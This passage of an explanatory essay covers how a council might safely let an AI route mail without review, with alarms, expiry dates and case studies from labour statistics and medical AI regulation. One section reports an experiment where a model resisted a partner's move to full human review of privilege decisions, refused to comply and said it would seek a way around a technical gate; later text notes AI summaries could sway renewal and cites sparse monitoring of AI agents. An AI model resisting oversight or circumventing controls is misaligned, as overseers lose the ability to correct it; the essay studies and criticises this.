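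| Alarm levels | The cumulative sum reaches 8; offices forward over 150 messages in a day; over 30 test answers change; two urgent messages that the filter missed go astray in a month |
| Person answerable | The head of the mailroom, or a named deputy, either of whom can suspend release at once |
| Expiry | One year after approval; clerks resume checking every message the next working day unless the council renews the rule |

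The exclusions list actions as well as messages, because a harmless label becomes harmful once another office uses it to close cases. The alarm for urgent mail allows for an occasional error by chance. The filter misses one urgent message a day, so if the AI misroutes 2% of those, it misroutes one about every 50 working days. Two such errors in the same month would happen by chance only about one month in sixteen.

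When the range of cases released without review changes, the alarms also have to be recalibrated. Suppose the council starts sending the 400 most doubtful messages to clerks. The error rate among released messages then falls from 2% to about 1.2%. If it later doubled to 2.4%, the daily audit would find 2.4 errors on average, which is still below the 2.9 that the cumulative sum subtracts each day. The chart would probably not raise an alarm for months.

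An expiry date is safer than a review date. If everyone forgets a review date, the AI carries on as before. If everyone forgets an expiry date, clerks start checking again the next morning at a cost of 4,000 euros a day, and somebody will soon ask why. (This only works if the council still has clerks who can do it.)

### Who may change the rule

The head of the mailroom runs the system and can reasonably answer for it, but shouldn't decide alone to widen the boundary, because the savings appear in the mailroom's budget. The council can let the head of the mailroom, the deputy or an auditor narrow the boundary immediately, and require approval from people outside the mailroom to widen or renew it. The internal auditor and the data protection officer are obvious candidates to give that approval. The offices that receive misrouted mail should also have a say, though perhaps not a veto, since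 they have to deal with the errors and gain little from the savings.

Li and colleagues argue that software can take over some of the checking of a system, but that people or institutions must keep the authority to revise its goals and standards. Whoever signs off also needs the evidence, and the time and power to act on it. Li and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

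### An AI that argued against fuller review

The AI shouldn't decide how closely people check it, and an experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) gives one reason. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, they trained language models on different "constitutions", or written sets of principles. One describes a virtuous agent with dignity and its own judgement, and another describes an agent that defers to human authority. The researchers then placed the models in 50 invented workplaces, running each scenario twice. In most scenarios, a second AI played a colleague who spent up to ten turns pressing the model to give up something it had, such as computing power or the right to act without approval. A third AI scored from 1 to 10 how hard the model held on to what it had.

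In one scenario, the model decides which documents a law firm may withhold from the other side as legally privileged. Associates spot-check about 2% of its decisions each week and agree with 99.1% of those they check. A junior partner suggests that a person check every privilege decision before documents go out. The model, which was trained on the virtuous constitution, scored 9. It recommended keeping the weekly spot-check and offered a trial on 500 documents instead of full sign-off. When the partner said that full sign-off would become firm policy, the model refused to comply on those terms and asked for a written extension of its autonomy. It also said it would press for a way around any technical gate.

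Some of the model's arguments were sound, since people do disagree about privilege and reviewing every document in a large case takes weeks. But 99.1% agreement did not support its argument that human review wasn't changing the outcomes. In the firm's largest case, which had 412,000 documents, a 0.9% disagreement rate means an associate would have decided differently on about 3,700. Once the other side has read a privileged letter, the disclosure can't be undone, so this isn't low-impact work. The trial on 500 documents would have produced only four or five disagreements, too few to draw conclusions from.

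The test has clear limits. The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, and they deliberately gave the partner a weak reason, an offhand remark over lunch. The model's instructions had already told it that checking every document doesn't scale and that the firm depended on its speed, and the partner invited it to argue its case. The score measures resistance whether or not resistance was justified. An ordinary commercial model might behave differently, since models trained on the deferential constitution resisted significantly less. (Those models were also easier to talk into harmful tasks, so training an AI to obey has its own cost.)

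An AI that summarises the mail router's audit results for the council's annual renewal could subtly influence the decision. AI agents at the leading AI companies already summarise and filter the results of tests on other AI models, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If the council uses an AI to draft the case for renewal, someone outside the mailroom should recount the errors from the original audit records.

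### When to review the rule

Some events should bring the review forward:

- The supplier installs a new model version, because the council's evidence covers only the old one.
- Another office starts using the outputs, or a new group of people starts writing to the council.
- The volume jumps. At 15,000 messages a day, a 2% error rate means 300 misrouted messages, as many as the human sorters used to misroute.
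- An alarm goes off and the cause turns out to be real.
- Somebody makes a serious complaint, even if the error rate looks normal.
- The law changes, for example if the British government redefines "meaningful human involvement".

Official rules differ on how often reviews should happen. The 2023 text of Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to update their impact assessments whenever a system's functions or scope change, and also on a schedule that they set themselves. The 2011 guidance on model risk from US bank regulators, known as SR 11-7, asked banks to review each model at least once a year. In October 2025, one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told smaller banks that it doesn't require annual model validation and that they can match the frequency to the risk. The largest online platforms in the EU undergo outside audits every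 year.

A yearly review seems about right for the council's mail, but only alongside the triggers for an early review. Without those triggers, if the supplier changed the model at a random point in the year, the council would find out six months late on average. The yearly review is better suited to slow changes that set off no alarm, such as a shift in who writes to the council or a two-day delay coming to matter more than it did.

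### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the cumulative sum reaches its limit. The log shows that the supplier changed the model eight working days ago, and the error rate has since doubled to 4%.

The head of the mailroom restores individual review first and investigates afterwards, because the council doesn't yet know what has gone wrong and the new version may be far worse on urgent messages than on the rest. At a 4% error rate, checking all 10,000 messages costs 4,000 euros a day and recovers only about 1,120. But the chart gives a false alarm only about once in eight years, so the council can afford a day or two of full review. If it then finds that the fault affects only parking questions, clerks can check those and leave the rest unchecked. Returning to the previous model version would be cheaper still, if the supplier allows it.

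Next, the council finds the affected messages. It released about 77,600 messages in those eight days, and about 3,100 went to the wrong office, twice the usual number. Rereading them all would cost 31,000 euros. If the old version is still available, the council can run the same messages through it and have clerks read only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3,000 messages, this costs 1,200 euros. It will miss mistakes that both versions make, but those didn't cause the alarm. Clerks should start with messages in the spam folder, because nobody else will open them.

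To correct an error, someone has to forward the message and undo any effects of the delay, such as a closed case, a missed deadline or a fee. The wrong labels must also stay out of the data for the AI's next version.

For most residents, a sentence of apology in the late reply is enough. Someone who missed a deadline may blame themselves, so they need to know that the council made the mistake and how to get the decision changed. If a message with personal details reached someone who shouldn't have seen it, the GDPR can require the council to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

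The council resumes unreviewed operation only after a new shadow run on mail that arrived after the repair. It shouldn't rely on the messages that exposed the fault, since the supplier may have tuned the repaired model to get those right. After the run, the people who approve changes to the boundary decide whether to resume, starting again with a tenth of the mail.

### Keeping people who can do the work

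At 500 messages per clerk, checking all the mail takes 20 clerks. Once the AI routes most of it unreviewed, the flagged messages and the daily audit take only about one clerk. If the other 19 leave, the council can't follow its own rule when an alarm goes off or the expiry date arrives, because it won't have enough clerks to check the mail.

An organization can move its clerks to other offices and call them back when necessary, but they will lose practice. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", the observation that automating a job leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. Staff turnover makes this worse. If one clerk in ten leaves each year and nobody trains replacements, about 12 from a group of 20 remain after five years.

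Sharing the daily audit among all 20 clerks would give each of them about 1,250 messages a year, or two and a half days of practice, at no extra cost. If that isn't enough, each clerk could also sort messages for half a day every month. This would take 120 working days a year in total. At 200 euros a day, it would cost the council 24,000 euros a year, about 2.4% of the million euros that checking every message would cost. The clerks should sort without seeing the AI's choices, so that they practise the whole job and the council finds out how accurate they still are.

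An organisation can also choose a simpler fallback. For example, a shop that loses its product recommendations can show every customer the same bestsellers, which needs no staff.

### Ten years of coding injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has moved a boundary of this kind in both directions over ten years. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, the bureau's survey of workplace injuries and illnesses collects more than 200,000 short descriptions a year. Each gets up to six codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the main and secondary objects that caused the harm. One wrong code hardly affects anybody, but many similar errors would distort the statistics.

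Before 2014, staff assigned every code, and they were not very consistent. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, reports that the Bureau hid the original codes for 1,000 cases and had three experts in different regions code each case independently. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements to determine the correct codes.

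The Bureau's manual process chose the right occupation code in 68.3% of cases, measured against these answers. The software then in use, a fairly simple statistical model, got 75.0% right, and a new neural network got 78.6%. Across all the codes, the neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process, even though the manual process included reviews at state and national level.

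These averages depend mostly on common injuries. The neural network chose the right code for the nature of the injury in 91.1% of cases, but it scored only 54 out of 100 on a measure that gives rare and common codes equal weight. The manual process did worse, scoring 38. Both were evidently much worse at coding rare injuries than common ones.

The Bureau released a code without human review only if the software's confidence exceeded a threshold. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes choosing the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 100%, using the software's code above it and the human code below it, and seeing which gives the best overall quality. Unlike the council's formula, this method ignores the cost of human coding, so it sends a case to a person whenever that improves the data. For unexpected events, his advice is to "move slowly",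 keep people in the loop, and hold back a sample of cases to reassess the software continually.

The Bureau first used the software only for review, as Oh notes, and then slowly widened its use over several years. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The last column averages the figures for all six codes, counting any code the Bureau hadn't yet automated as zero.

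| Survey year | Occupation | Event | Average of six codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 4% |
| 2015 | 60% | 0% | 27% |
| 2016 | 75% | 14% | 42% |
| 2017 | 77% | 46% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 81% | 81% |

The Bureau sensibly left the event, the code that staff most often got wrong, until the third year. The share rose sharply in 2018, when the neural network replaced the older models. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reported that staff used the saved time to follow up with companies and review the coded results.

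The two falls are the more useful part of the record. In 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and common. The share of codes that people assigned more than doubled, from 15% to 34%. After training the software on those cases, the Bureau automated their coding too. The rule was crude, but it didn't depend on the AI detecting unfamiliar cases. The council could do the same with a new tax by sending every message that mentions "second home" to a clerk until it has tested the AI on such messages.

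In 2023, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification, and the average fell to 81%. The new classification probably caused the drop, since occupation codes, which belong to a separate system, rose from 83% to 89% in the same year. Measure had warned in a 2017 paper that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until there was enough new training data. The Bureau could return to manual coding only because it still employed people who knew how to code by hand.

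The yearly shares measure how much the software coded, not how often it was wrong. The accuracy test used cases from 2011, and the model has changed twice since 2017, so the sample the Bureau holds back is better evidence of the software's recent accuracy.

### British L-plates and American change plans

Regulators of medical AI also have to decide how fast to extend trust. On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations for the United Kingdom. The medicines regulator, MHRA, had set up the commission a year earlier. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one proposal to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once evidence from real use showed that it was safe and performed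 well. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use.

The early stages could run at hospitals and other providers that have shown they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting declines in performance. Contracts would divide the remaining duties so that front-line staff don't carry all of them. Patients who received substandard care would have access to redress.

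These are recommendations, and the government has yet to respond. MHRA's summary doesn't give a pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. Utah's first prescription pilot had the same weak point. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

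Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for changes to a device's software, together with the device itself. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

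Each design covers a gap in the other. If a model receives full authorisation under L-plates and its maker updates it a week later, the evidence from the supervised stage no longer describes the product. A change plan sets the tests for that update in advance, but it doesn't by itself give a new device a supervised start. The British commission seems to want both, since it also asks the MHRA for ways to authorise changes in advance.

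The council could adopt a similar rule and accept a supplier's update without a new shadow run if no more than 30 of the 500 test answers change and no answer for an urgent message goes from right to wrong. Any other update would need the full procedure. It would be useful for the supplier to know these limits in advance, but it shouldn't know the 500 messages.

### Moving too slowly and moving too fast

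A boundary that moves too slowly wastes people's attention. Each year that the council checks all its mail unnecessarily, it spends about 860,000 euros more than the checks recover. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code the agents produce. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, so some of that review probably catches little.

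Delaying automation can also make results worse. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics had waited until 2020 to automate any coding, its injury data would probably have contained more errors in the meantime, because manual coding was less accurate than the software.

Ending review too early can remove the checks that would reveal the mistake, because the clerks stop correcting the AI's work. If the council waits too long instead, those corrections keep showing how seldom the AI is wrong, and the council can change the rule next month. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how little people now see of AI agents' work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, which by the paper's estimate is 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less.

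The fifty transcripts a week come from those the monitoring software flags, so they can't show what it misses. The tiny percentage isn't a serious problem by itself, because fifty a week drawn at random from all the activity would add up to a respectable sample in a few months.

Moving fast is therefore much less dangerous for an organisation that keeps a random audit, because it can still discover its mistake. Many organisations don't keep one, and only 20% of the developers in the survey said they log or audit what their agents do. The developers with the best reason to stop reading every line often lack the records they need to do so safely.

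The right speed also depends on how quickly an audit can expose errors. For the council's ordinary mail, a month of checks is enough to notice that the AI has become worse than the sorters. For urgent messages, a random sample would take years, so the clerks should keep reading the 300 messages that the filter flags each day. Those checks cost 120 euros a day, which is more than they save if the AI misroutes fewer than about 0.4% of urgent messages. To show that the error rate is that low, the council would need about 790 urgent messages in a row without an error. The filter catches nine urgent messages a day, so this would take at least four months.
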